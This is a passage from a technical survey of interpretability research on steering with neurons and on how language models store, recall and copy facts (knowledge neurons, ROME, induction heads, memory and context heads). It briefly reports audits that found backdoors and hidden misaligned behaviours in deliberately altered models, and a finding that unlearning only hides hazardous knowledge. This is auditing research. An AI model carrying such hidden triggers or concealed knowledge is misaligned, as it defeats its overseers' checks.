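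On ordinary assistant tasks with no character to play, the same push had a much smaller effect. At a dose of 0.3, the warmth rating fell from 3.28 to 3.06 and the task-completion rating from 4.06 to 3.97. The dose was the same in both settings, so later layers must respond differently depending on the prompt. "A neuron for emotional distance" therefore fairly describes L9N7515's effect on this character, but it may be a poor description of what the neuron does in general.

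People detected less of a difference than the models did. Chawla and Dhiman recorded only one reviewer's answers in a blind comparison of L9N7515 replies with random-neuron replies. The reviewer judged many pairs to be about the same, but picked the L9N7515 reply as more distant when they perceived a difference. The study also did not compare steering the neuron with using a difference-of-means vector or telling the character to be guarded, so it shows that one neuron can control the style, but not that it is a good way to do so.

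### Neurons and trained methods

In their second November post, Shone and Dunlap compared steering with neurons to trained methods on open models. They selected the neurons without training or labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that activated each one most, automatic descriptions, and J-lens readings of their write vectors. The selected write vectors steered the models about as well as the trained methods did.

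This result is better than the catalogue's failed recipes would suggest, possibly because of how the neurons were selected. Two of the three kinds of evidence can describe a neuron's input, but the J-lens shows what its write vector tends to promote, which is what matters when steering adds a constant amount of that vector. Arad and colleagues got their improvement the same way, by choosing units for their outputs. A large model also has hundreds of thousands of write vectors to choose from, and Cheng and colleagues showed with refusal vectors that quite different directions can act through the same later weights. A neuron's write vector can therefore work well without being close to the vector that training would find.

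The same neurons did less well as detectors. They usually recognised harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier can combine evidence from many neurons, and it learns from the labels how to separate harmful text from harmless text. A trained classifier is still the better choice when good labels are available, but neurons are more useful when there are none, for instance because nobody yet knows what behaviour to look for.

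Shone and Dunlap tested that situation with models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours. Some had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Others had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task, or had acquired a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Neurons helped an auditor find these behaviours. Fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights, so each neuron in the altered model has a counterpart in the original, and the researchers could compare the two models neuron by neuron. They found that fine-tuning had reused functions the neurons already had. Steering vectors don't allow the same comparison, because a researcher must know which behaviour to contrast before computing one.

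## Which units carry memorised facts

Language models are often described as storing facts in their MLPs and handling the prompt with attention. The claim about MLPs comes from a few studies published between 2020 and 2023, on models that are old and small by current standards. Most of the terms researchers still use come from these studies, but later work has undercut several of their conclusions. The studies also tested different senses of "carry": whether a unit's weights store a fact, whether its activation transports the fact during a run, or only whether its output promotes the right answer.

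### Key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that an MLP matches patterns in its input and writes an associated output for each match. In an MLP without gates, each neuron has one reading vector k and one write vector w, so the layer's output for an input x is

> m = f(k₁·x) w₁ + f(k₂·x) w₂ + f(k₃·x) w₃ + …

The paper calls k a key and w a value because attention also compares an input with keys and adds up values. The main difference is that attention weights sum to 1, while MLP activations can have any total.

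To test the matching, the researchers took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and picked 160 of its 65,536 neurons at random. For each neuron, they found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns among them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In the first nine layers, most patterns were superficial, such as ending with the word "substitutes". Neurons in later layers responded more to topics, such as television shows.

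To test the neurons' outputs, the researchers multiplied each write vector by the unembedding matrix and compared the top-scoring token with the next word in the neuron's most activating text. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. From layer 11, the match rate rose to as much as 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. One neuron in layer 15 promoted "part", which was the next word in 92% of its 50 most activating texts, including one that ended "owing in large".

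This is good evidence that some neurons pair a pattern with a suitable next word. But the patterns were mostly phrases and topics, and completing "in large part" doesn't require knowing a fact about the world. The experiments also gave a reason to doubt that one neuron would hold a whole fact. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active at once, and in at least 68% of cases no neuron had the same top token as the layer. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time.

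Even an MLP layer's combined output seldom determined the model's prediction. When adding that output to the residual stream changed the top-ranked token, the new one was usually not the top-ranked token of either the stream or the MLP output alone.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) later returned to this view of MLPs as an alternative to learned features. It compares how well people can interpret the units, which is a different question from whether the units store facts.

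### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues began the search for the units that carry individual facts. They used BERT, which fills in a blank instead of continuing a text, and 27,738 facts, each worded in about nine ways (for example, "The capital of Ireland is ___").

For each MLP neuron at the position of the blank, they raised the activation from 0 to its natural value a in 20 steps and measured how the probability p of the right answer responded:

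> score = a × (average slope of p between 0 and a)

The score is an average slope times a distance, so it approximates the total change, p(a) − p(0). Setting only that neuron to zero would lower the answer's probability by about this much.

The researchers kept neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the best one, then discarded any that did not meet that threshold for most wordings of the same fact. The second filter was meant to remove neurons that responded to a particular phrasing. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the last layers. However, the researchers had adjusted the second filter until the average fell between two and five, so this result doesn't show that BERT needs only four neurons to store a fact.

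Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero reduced the probability of the answer by 29% on average, which would take a 50% probability down to about 36%. Doubling their activations increased the probability by 31%. Zeroing or doubling neurons chosen only for being highly active changed it by less than 2%.

The zeroing result is unsurprising, because the score already measures almost the same thing. Doubling is a more independent test, and so is an experiment on text from the web. In the web experiment, the neurons' average activation was 0.485 when a text mentioned both halves of a fact and the blank replaced the answer, and 0.019 when it mentioned only the subject and the blank replaced a random word. But these texts also differ in what kind of word is missing. A neuron that promotes cities in general would be more active when the missing word is "Dublin" than when it is "enjoy".

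Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average. Two facts with different relations shared only 0.09, so the method was not simply finding the same few neurons every time. Still, 27,738 facts with about four neurons each make roughly 115,000 fact-neuron pairings, and BERT has only 36,864 MLP neurons. Even if the pairings were spread evenly across every layer, the average neuron would belong to about three facts.

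The method selects neurons by their effect on the answer, so it tests promotion, which *Darkness Visible* found to be a poor guide to storage in GPT-2. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) objected more broadly that the same methods also find and edit neurons that control grammar, such as whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these". Grammatical agreement is a pattern in text, so a neuron that passes the test may encode only such a pattern. The measured effects are still real, but they don't show that a neuron contains a piece of knowledge.

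### Causal tracing and rank-one editing

In 2022, Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. It uses three runs of the model:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle".
2. The experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. The experimenter repeats the noisy run but restores some activations from the first run.

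The effect of restoring activations is the resulting increase in the answer's probability. If the probability of "Seattle" falls from 90% to 10% in the noisy run and restoring an activation raises it to 40%, the effect is 30 percentage points.

Across about a thousand facts, the noise reduced the probability of the answer by 18.6 points on average. Much of the recovery came from the middle layers at the last token of the subject (in this example, the end of "Needle"). Restoring MLP outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

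These numbers show which activations, when restored, are enough to partly recover the answer. This is evidence about how information moves through the model. A restored activation need not contain the answer itself, as in the example of Kenya and Africa. The noise was added to the subject's name, so restoring an activation may only make it easier for later layers to identify the subject.

Meng and colleagues then tested storage by changing weights. Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), treats a whole MLP as the memory. Let k be the list of all its neurons' activations at the end of the subject, and let W be the matrix whose columns are their write vectors. The MLP's output is Wk, and the experimenter wants it to be v instead, a vector that leads the model to give a new answer. The simplest suitable change is

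> W′ = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ / (k·k)

The added matrix has rank one because it is the product of a column vector and a row vector. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For another subject, whose activations are j, the output becomes

> W′j = Wj + (j·k / k·k) (v − Wk)

With three neurons, suppose the edited subject's activations are k = (2, 1, 0) and another subject's are j = (0, 1, 3). Then j·k = 1 and k·k = 5, so the other subject receives a fifth of the change. ROME reduces such side effects by adjusting the formula to account for which activations occur together in ordinary text.

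ROME's weight edit pushes every subject along the same direction, v − Wk, by an amount that depends on the subject's activations. It therefore amounts to context-dependent steering, like GPT-6 Astra's edit to the small Qwen model. The memory unit also differs from the one in the knowledge-neuron studies, because ROME's key is a pattern across all 6,400 neurons in one of GPT-2 XL's MLPs.

When ROME was tested on replacing known facts with false ones, the new answer became more likely than the old one in practically every case, and in 96% of cases when the question was reworded. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* applied stricter tests and found that edits often failed to carry over to the reverse of a relation or to a synonym of the new answer. This suggests that ROME often changes which words follow a subject without making all the other changes that learning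 a new fact would require.

### Why a successful edit does not locate a fact

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, causal tracing is little help in choosing which layer to edit to change a fact. In 2023, Hase and colleagues measured the tracing effect and how well an edit worked for each fact and layer. Once they accounted for which layer was edited, the tracing effect barely improved predictions of whether the edit would succeed. This is a reason to doubt that causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, since if it did, it should also help locate where to edit.

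For example, suppose the MLP in layer 10 adds 5 to the logit of "Paris" after a mention of the Eiffel Tower. An experimenter could edit layer 20 to add 10 to the logit of "Rome" in the same context. The model would answer "Rome", although layer 20 had never held the fact and layer 10 would still hold the association with Paris. An edit could override a fact at any layer that receives a recognisable signal for the subject and whose output can still affect the answer.

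The finding shows that the layer with the largest tracing effect isn't necessarily the best one to edit. It is still consistent with the observation that MLP outputs at the subject affect the answer, and it hasn't changed practice much. According to *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), MEMIT, a later method for making many edits at once, and its successors still choose which layers to edit based on the original tracing work.

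### Recall in three steps

Geva, Bastings and colleagues proposed a more complete account in 2023. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J by blocking attention from the last position to chosen earlier positions, a few layers at a time, and checking when the answer got worse. The answer depended on information from the relation words reaching the last position in earlier layers, and information from the subject reaching it in later ones.

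In one account of how a model completes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", early MLPs add many attributes of the Eiffel Tower, perhaps including Paris, France and iron, to the residual stream at the end of its name. Attention then brings information about the relation, "in the city of", to the last position. Attention heads in later layers use that information to extract the matching attribute from the subject's position.

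This account explains why MLPs at the subject's last token appeared so important in causal tracing. Most of its direct evidence is about how information moves between positions, since blocking attention shows when the last position needs information from elsewhere. Removing the output of early MLPs also gave evidence about where the attributes come from, because far fewer of them then appeared at the subject's position.

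They also found, contrary to the slogan, that the heads that extracted the answer often contained the association between subject and attribute in their own weights. A head's value and output matrices can turn one vector into another, so a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" can write "Paris" even if no earlier MLP has written it. Such a head stores the fact itself rather than copying a word from the prompt.

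### Recall as a sum

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda argued in 2024 that even this sequence is too simple. In prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", they found several mechanisms that each add to the final logits. Some attention heads respond to the subject and promote many things connected with it, while others respond to the relation and promote many answers of the right kind, whatever the subject. Some heads do both, and MLPs also contribute.

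The right answer can have the highest logit because it is the only token that all these contributions raise. The next table illustrates this with invented logits for three candidates.

| Source | Italy | Rome | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that respond to "Colosseum" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Heads that respond to "country" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Either group of heads alone would give Italy a probability of 47%, tied with another candidate answer, but together they give it 79%. Neither group alone contains the fact that the Colosseum is in Italy in a form sufficient to answer the question.

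Additive recall is evidence against there being a single place where a model looks up a fact. It may also explain why methods that score units by their effect on an answer can keep finding the same units, because the heads for "country" would influence every question about which country something is in.

### Many neurons with related meanings

If a model recalls a fact by summing the contributions of many neurons, removing any one neuron should usually leave its answer unchanged. Suppose "Paris" has a logit 6 higher than the next most likely city, and ten neurons each contribute 1 to that difference. Setting one of them to zero lowers the odds of Paris against the other city from about 400 to 1 to about 150 to 1, which would hardly ever change the answer. The experimenter would have to set seven of them to zero to put the other city ahead.

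Shone and Dunlap found this kind of redundancy in the first of their two November 2026 posts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that a model recalls a fact through several paths, each of which a researcher can interpret. The groups of neurons that Arora and colleagues found for Dallas, Texas and Austin are similar in this respect. Earlier researchers had treated such redundancy as a reason to give up on neurons, because a fact spread over many units might be unreadable in any one of them.

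In layer 28 of Llama's 32 layers, the same neuron adds "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel author. This is an example of what part of such a path can look like. The neuron's output alone can't represent either fact, because it is the same vector for both questions.

The neuron may also store part of the two facts, depending on what activates it. Its reading vectors might respond directly to signs of password cracking and of the Gospels, in which case its weights would link both subjects to the name. Or earlier layers might already have written something like "John" into the stream, and the neuron might only strengthen it. Its effect on the answer would be the same either way, so an experimenter would have to find out which earlier components activate it on each question.

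The finding weakens the objection that distributed facts are unreadable, but neurons can be related to a fact without being sufficient for the model to recall it. A researcher who finds neurons for Paris, France and famous towers has learned what the model uses to answer a question about the Eiffel Tower, but may still not know how much each neuron contributes or whether the model would answer correctly with only those neurons.

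### Hidden and removed knowledge

The difference between storing a fact and expressing it matters for unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge. Developers might use it to remove private data or information that could help someone cause harm. They usually test whether it worked by asking the model questions about the subject, which it should answer badly.

Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had undergone unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Unlearning methods for this benchmark train a model to forget the contents of a chosen set of texts. Shone and Dunlap compared each altered model with its original neuron by neuron, as they had done for models with hidden behaviours.

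Most of the unlearning methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Where unlearning generalised, it seemed to work like a backdoor, with the model recognising the subject and behaving differently. Similarly, in the Eiffel Tower example, an override in layer 20 changes the answer but leaves the original association in layer 10.

A low score after unlearning therefore shows that the model no longer expresses the knowledge under the test conditions, but it is much weaker evidence that the weights no longer contain it. This matters most for open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can change them. The result covers one subject area and a particular set of methods, so it doesn't show that removal is impossible.

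### Conflicts between two memorised facts

The other half of the slogan says that attention handles the prompt. One way to test it is to look at what attention does when the prompt contains no answer and the model has to choose between two memories. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, published such a study in January. (Conflicts between the prompt and memory, which have received far more research, may work differently.)

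Researchers further trained four open models on short biographies of 2,000 invented people. For half of these people, the data also included a second biography with a different university or employer. Niels Cavalli, for example, studied at the University of Ukopnwm in one and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. When a prompt about a person with two biographies stopped just before the conflicting name, the models gave each answer an average probability of between 34% and 43%. In 49% to 69% of cases, depending on the model, each answer ranked first for at least one of five wordings of the prompt, so the models had evidently retained both.

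The researchers also trained a copy of each model on just one biography per person, then compared the copies with the logit lens. In GPT-2 XL, the predictions of both versions became more certain up to layer 40 of 48. After that, predictions kept becoming more certain in the version trained on one biography per person, but became less certain in the version trained on two. The other models showed the same pattern near their final layers. According to the logit lens, attention blocks changed the probabilities of the two answers more than MLPs did, so the researchers concentrated on attention.

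Their main test used cases where the model gave the answer from the second biography. They copied in attention outputs from the single-biography version and counted how often the model switched to the answer from the first biography. They tried this with the most effective single attention layer, then with the 30 heads, from any layer, that had contributed most to the unwanted answer. They repeated the test with real people, places and events, using conflicts they had created by training on altered facts.

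| Model | Invented people, best layer | Invented people, 30 heads | Real subjects, best layer | Real subjects, 30 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21% | 68% | 14% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 62% | 81% | 43% | 53% |
| OPT-2.7B | 67% | 98% | 30% | 61% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59% | 92% | 27% | 35% |

The most effective layers were always among the last few. Random sets of heads were less effective than the selected ones, so general disruption did not cause the switches. GPT-2 XL looks resistant partly because 30 heads are a small share of its 1,200.

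Some of the selected heads supported both answers. In OPT-2.7B, zeroing all 30 switched the answer in 48% of cases, but zeroing only the heads that supported the unwanted answer, about 14 on average, switched it in 99%. The two facts about a person therefore seem to reach the output partly through different heads, and removing a shared head weakens both.

Pham and colleagues also looked for heads that settle conflicts in general. They patched only the heads that were among the top contributors in at least half of all cases. This switched the answer in 5% to 52% of cases for invented people and 3% to 29% for real subjects. They see no sign of a dedicated mechanism for resolving conflicts. They suggest that separate circuits retrieve each fact, and that the prompt determines which has the stronger effect.

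Attention clearly does more than process the text of the prompt, since neither university appears there and changing a few heads still decides which one the model names. But the experiments test how information moves between positions, and the patching results would be the same under two explanations. A late head may be copying "Ukopnwm" from the position of Cavalli's name, where an earlier MLP had written it, as in the three-step account. Or the head's own weights may turn a representation of Cavalli into the name of the university.

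Pham and colleagues did not intervene on MLPs and acknowledge that this leaves the MLPs' role largely unexamined. The logit lens is also less reliable in earlier layers, so the conflict may exist well before it becomes visible in the late layers. The models learned these facts from 20 or 40 passes through a small set of texts, which may not store them the way ordinary training does. Patching in MLP activations from the single-biography version at the position of the person's name would directly test whether the two memories already compete there.

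## Which units carry information from the prompt

The names of Niels Cavalli's two universities came from the model's weights. When the answer is in the prompt instead, only attention can move it to the final position.

### Induction heads

The induction head is the best-understood copying mechanism. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define it by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and it raises the logit of the attended token. For example, given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the head raises the logit of "sat".

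In the simplest version, two heads in different layers work together. Take the sequence "cat sat down cat". The earlier head attends from each position to the one before it, and writes which token was there. The stream at "sat" then represents both "sat" and "preceded by cat". In a later layer, the induction head computes its query from the current token, "cat", and its keys from what the earlier head wrote. Only the key at "sat" matches. If a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0, the attention weights are:

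| Position | Token | Preceding token | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | none | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | sat | cat | 5 | 98.0% |
| 3 | down | sat | 0 | 0.7% |
| 4 | cat | down | 0 | 0.7% |

The induction head then copies almost entirely from "sat". If full attention to "sat" would add 4 to its logit, the head adds 3.9.

Neither head's weights contain anything about cats. The same two heads would complete a sequence of nonsense words that never occurred in training, so they are copying information from the prompt rather than retrieving it from their weights.

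Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence that induction heads explain most learning from context in small models without MLPs, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. Later ablations supply some of the missing causal evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed every induction head in models that had to predict artificial token sequences from earlier examples. Performance fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. It also fell sharply in a model with 3 billion, but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

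Induction heads also belong to a larger group of closely connected heads. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, found such a group using only the weights, by measuring how closely each component's writing directions match the reading directions of later components. The group contains all five known induction heads in GPT-2 Small and two heads known for copying people's names. Ablating the whole group removed 94.7% of the model's copying. Wang also used these measurements to identify two dimensions of the residual stream, and deleting them removed 82–96% of induction in six models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

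### Heads for memory and heads for the prompt

Random tokens make copying easy to study because a model can't predict them from memory. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) studied how copying competes with recall, using prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They paired 248 countries with one another's capitals, which gave about 63,000 prompts, and counted how often each model gave the memorised answer (Warsaw) or the prompt's answer (London).

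Models gave the memorised answer more often when the country was common in the training data. They were less likely to copy the prompt's city if that city was common. Larger models relied more on memory.

The researchers then looked for attention heads that promoted one answer over the other. For each head, they calculated how much its output raised the logit of Warsaw relative to London. In Pythia-1.4B, one head in layer 15 stood out as a "memory head". The unmodified model gave the prompt's answer 26% of the time and the memorised answer 43% of the time. When they multiplied this head's values by −0.7, the model gave the prompt's answer 86% of the time and the memorised answer 4% of the time.

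Multiplying a head's output by a negative number reverses its effect, which is a larger change than switching the head off. If the head normally raises Warsaw by 3 relative to London, multiplying by −0.7 makes it lower Warsaw by 2.1, a change of 5.1. The experiment therefore shows that the memory head can strongly affect the answer, but not that most memorised answers depend on it. Amplifying the head raised the share of memorised answers only to 50%, and the best "in-context head" had a weaker effect than the memory head.

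The memory head also turned out to be specialised for geography. Its output weights mostly promoted geographical words. When Yu and colleagues made the same change while testing other kinds of facts, such as which company developed a product, both answers became less common and invalid replies increased.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced the competition between stored knowledge and the prompt in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They used only questions that the models answered correctly when the prompt contained no false statement. Zeroing MLP outputs had an effect in early layers but almost none in late ones, while attention mattered in middle and late layers at the last position.

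They then blocked attention from the last position to particular words. Suppose the model reads that the capital of France is Rome but still answers "Paris". Blocking attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, as expected, but blocking attention to "France" in the same sentence made it less likely. The false sentence therefore helps both answers, because it contains a city to copy and a country from which the model can recall the real capital.

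When the prompt contained both a true and a false statement, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time. In those cases it copied the capital from the true statement instead of extracting it from the country's name as before. So a model may copy a fact it could have recalled, and the answer alone doesn't show which it did.

Jin and colleagues used gradients to estimate how important each head was to the answer from the model's memory and to the answer from the prompt. They called the top 5% for each answer "memory heads" and "context heads", and claimed that the two kinds may play mutually exclusive roles when the answers conflict. Removing heads of one kind shifted eight models towards the other source, which supports the labels for the kind of prompt they used.

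### Heads that switch roles

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) compared a one-sentence contradiction, which is an unusual kind of evidence, with a coherent paragraph that argues for the same false answer. They ranked the heads of a small Gemma model by their effect in the one-sentence conflict, then measured the four strongest "context heads" in both cases. The table gives changes in the probability of each answer, in percentage points.

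| Layer and head | Prompt's answer, one sentence | Memorised answer, one sentence | Prompt's answer, paragraph | Memorised answer, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +18 | −3 | +4 | −3 |
| 15, 6 | +16 | −4 | +8 | −4 |
| 9, 3 | +13 | −8 | −17 | +9 |
| 13, 5 | +11 | −3 | −13 | +7 |

Half of the heads reversed their effect and acted as memory heads when the false answer came in a paragraph. (The paper's labels are confusing here. It describes the numbers as the result of knocking each head out, in which case a head whose removal favours the prompt's answer must itself have favoured memory. The reversal is the same either way.)

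Li and colleagues also removed whole attention blocks and MLPs. Removing almost any of them made the memorised answer less likely when the prompt had no false context, but more likely when it contained a false paragraph. Part of this contrast is probably a floor effect. In paragraph conflicts the memorised answer had a probability of only about 3%, so most disturbances had little room to lower it further. The heads in the table are better evidence, because removing two of them had the opposite effect to removing the other two on the same prompts.

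A head can switch roles without any change in its weights because its output depends on what earlier layers have written to the stream. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a toy transformer that has one head in each of two layers. The head in layer 1 records which token came before each position, as in the induction example. The head in layer 2 can both copy and recall. It favours the memorised answer when

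> e^(recall score) × recall strength > e^(copy score) × copy strength

The scores determine how much the head attends to the country and to the city in the prompt. The strengths measure how much the head promotes the corresponding answers.

Suppose both strengths are 1 and only three positions matter. The layer-2 head gives "London" a score of 2 because the layer-1 head has marked it as the word that followed "is" last time. It gives "Poland" a score of 1 because its weights link countries to capitals, and it gives the remaining word a score of 0. Removing the layer-1 head erases the mark, so the score for "London" falls to 0.

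| Layer-1 head | Attention to "London" | Attention to "Poland" | Attention to the other word | Answer the layer-2 head favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 67% | 24% | 9% | London |
| Removed | 21% | 58% | 21% | Warsaw |

An experimenter studying the intact model would call the layer-2 head a context head, but once the layer-1 head is removed, the same weights favour memory. Li and colleagues prove that ordinary training on both tasks produces such a head in a simplified version of this model.

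The toy model also suggests why interventions that work separately may not work together. Changing early heads alters the input to later ones, so the effects of changing each head alone need not add up. In the small Gemma model, the best single intervention raised the memorised answer's probability from 3% to 12% in paragraph conflicts. The best three together raised it to 24%, but the best ten raised it only to 14%.

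### How much depends on the wording

Fouilhé and colleagues cite the role-switching result as a reason to doubt that changing a single head would steer a model reliably. Their experiments on 31 models show how much small changes in the text affect whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory, though they did not test heads.

One comparison kept the false statement the same and changed only the wording after it. With the usual question-and-answer format, Qwen3-14B favoured the memorised capital in 0% of cases. It did so in 95% of cases when the prompt continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is", with the country changed to match each case. Replacing the one-sentence contradiction with a coherent passage moved all 31 models towards the prompt's answer, typically by 19 percentage points.

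Post-training had no consistent effect on how much the models relied on memory. Across six kinds of fact, it made the Qwen3 models rely on memory less, by 13 points on average, while the instruction-tuned Ministral models relied on it more, by 21 points. Yu and colleagues had found that how common a country is influenced older models, but this effect disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models.

Some results fit a simple copying mechanism. Stating the falsehood twice moved every Pythia model to the prompt's answer in 85–97% of cases. Changing "is London" to "is not London" had little effect on the smallest Pythia model, which is expected if it copied the city and ignored the "not". But the same change made Pythia-12B choose the prompt's city less often, by 42 percentage points.

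The researchers also added 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells to the prompt. Pythia-2.8B chose the prompt's answer 92.5% of the time when the prose stood between the false statement and the question, but 40.7% of the time when the prose came first and the false statement immediately preceded the question. This is hard to explain, because the opposite should have happened if recent text simply had a stronger influence on induction heads. The effect of the unrelated prose also did not carry over to other model families, where it often made copying less common, by as much as 39 percentage points.

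Using the logit lens, Fouilhé and colleagues found that in every model family, the two answers clearly separated only in the second half of the layers. This agrees with the late heads that Yu's and Jin's groups found. But a head's score in one prompt format is evidence only about that format, so researchers would have to repeat the test with other wordings before calling it a context head in general.

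### Entropy neurons

Attention can bring "London" to the final position, but MLP neurons there can affect how confidently the model predicts it. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how a group of neurons in the last layer does this. They are called entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the output, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over possible tokens.

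An entropy neuron's write vector lies almost entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix maps nearly to zero, so it has little direct effect on any logit. But it makes the final stream longer, and the final normalisation then shrinks everything else in the stream. Suppose the useful part of the stream has length 3 and the neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length becomes 5, so after normalisation the useful part is 3/5 as large as it would have been without the neuron. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1.2, 0.6 and 0, which keeps the tokens in the same order but makes the model less confident, with probabilities of 54%, 30% and 16% instead of 67%, 24% and 9%.

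Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons reduce a model's confidence when it continues a repeated sequence. They interpret this as a hedge against confident errors, since the text may stop repeating. *INTRYGUE* (2026) gives causal evidence that induction heads activate these neurons and that the neurons spread out the output distribution. Ablating the five strongest induction heads lowered the entropy neurons' activations. Ablating 30 entropy neurons made the output less spread out, whereas ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer had almost no effect.

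If entropy neurons suppress copying, removing them might make a model give the prompt's answer instead of the one it memorized. *Context Copying Modulation* tested this in five models, using prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The researchers set about 6 to 14 last-layer neurons in each model to their average activations, then compared the results with those for 100 random sets of the same size. The figures in brackets are the averages for the random sets.

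| Model | All answers that changed source | Memorised answers that switched to the prompt's | Other answers that switched to the prompt's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 0.0% (1.2%) | 3.3% (0.4%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.0% (0.7%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 0.4% (0.2%) | 2.5% (0.3%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 0.5% (0.9%) | 6.2% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 2.2% (0.6%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |

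"Other answers" are those that matched neither the prompt nor the model's memory. In four of the models, the answers that ablation turned into copies of the prompt were mainly of this kind. Mistral was the only model in which ablating entropy neurons switched memorised answers to the prompt's answer much more often than ablating random neurons did. The paper concludes that entropy neurons suppress copying, and they do seem to suppress it slightly in most of the models. The data give much less support to the claim that they control whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt.

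The small effects are expected because the models always output the top-ranked token, and a neuron that only rescales the logits can't change which token that is. The switches probably happened in near-ties, where the neurons' small effects beyond rescaling could change the top-ranked token. Measuring the probabilities of the two answers, instead of counting switches, would better test neurons that act on confidence.

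In GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Llama, the ablations changed more answers than 98% or 99% of random sets did, but the figure was only 92.5% in Pythia and 91% in Mistral. The result also depends on the replacement value. In Llama, setting the neurons to their median changed 0.1% of answers, while setting them to a value far above their average changed 99.5%. The 99.5% result shows how an extreme activation can affect the output, but it is weak evidence about the neurons' normal role.

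### Conflicts between pictures and memory

Both head studies placed the decisive competition in late layers, but *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026), an experiment with models that accept images, points to something that happens earlier. The researchers gave the models a false statement in text, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, then asked about the building by name or by showing a picture of it. They kept only cases in which the model could recognise the picture and answer correctly without the false statement.

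The models often followed the false statement when the question gave a name and ignored it when the question showed a picture. The table gives the share of memorised answers for some of the largest gaps and for the one model with almost no gap.

| Model | Question | Named | Pictured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Country of a building | 2% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Artist of a work | 4% | 52% |
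| Ministral-3-8B | Artist of a work | 26% | 75% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Country of a building | 4% | 3% |

The researchers looked for the cause in the first three of these models. They started by ablating MLPs, five layers at a time, at the positions of the name or picture. They measured the effect on the margin

> log P(memorised answer) − log P(prompt's answer)

Removing early or early-to-middle MLPs lowered the margin substantially for pictures but made much less difference for names. This suggests that the MLPs promote the memorised answer when the input is a picture but contribute little when it is a name. The evidence is not conclusive, because removing MLPs at the picture's positions might also stop the model from recognising the building.

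The researchers next investigated why MLPs contributed so little for names, when they normally supply facts about a named subject. They stopped the name's positions from attending to the false statement in every layer from the first up to a chosen one, and the margin moved strongly towards the memorised answer. When they repeated this but restored the MLP outputs at those positions to their values from the unblocked run, most of the shift disappeared. The false statement had therefore acted largely by making those MLPs promote the memorised answer less.

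Blocking attention had only a small effect for pictures, so the false statement had not suppressed recall in the same way. Paraselli and colleagues proposed that the difference comes from timing. A name is recognisable in the first few layers, early enough for attention to connect it with the false statement before the MLPs have added much. A picture takes more layers to become a representation of the Eiffel Tower, which is too late for the false statement to suppress recall.

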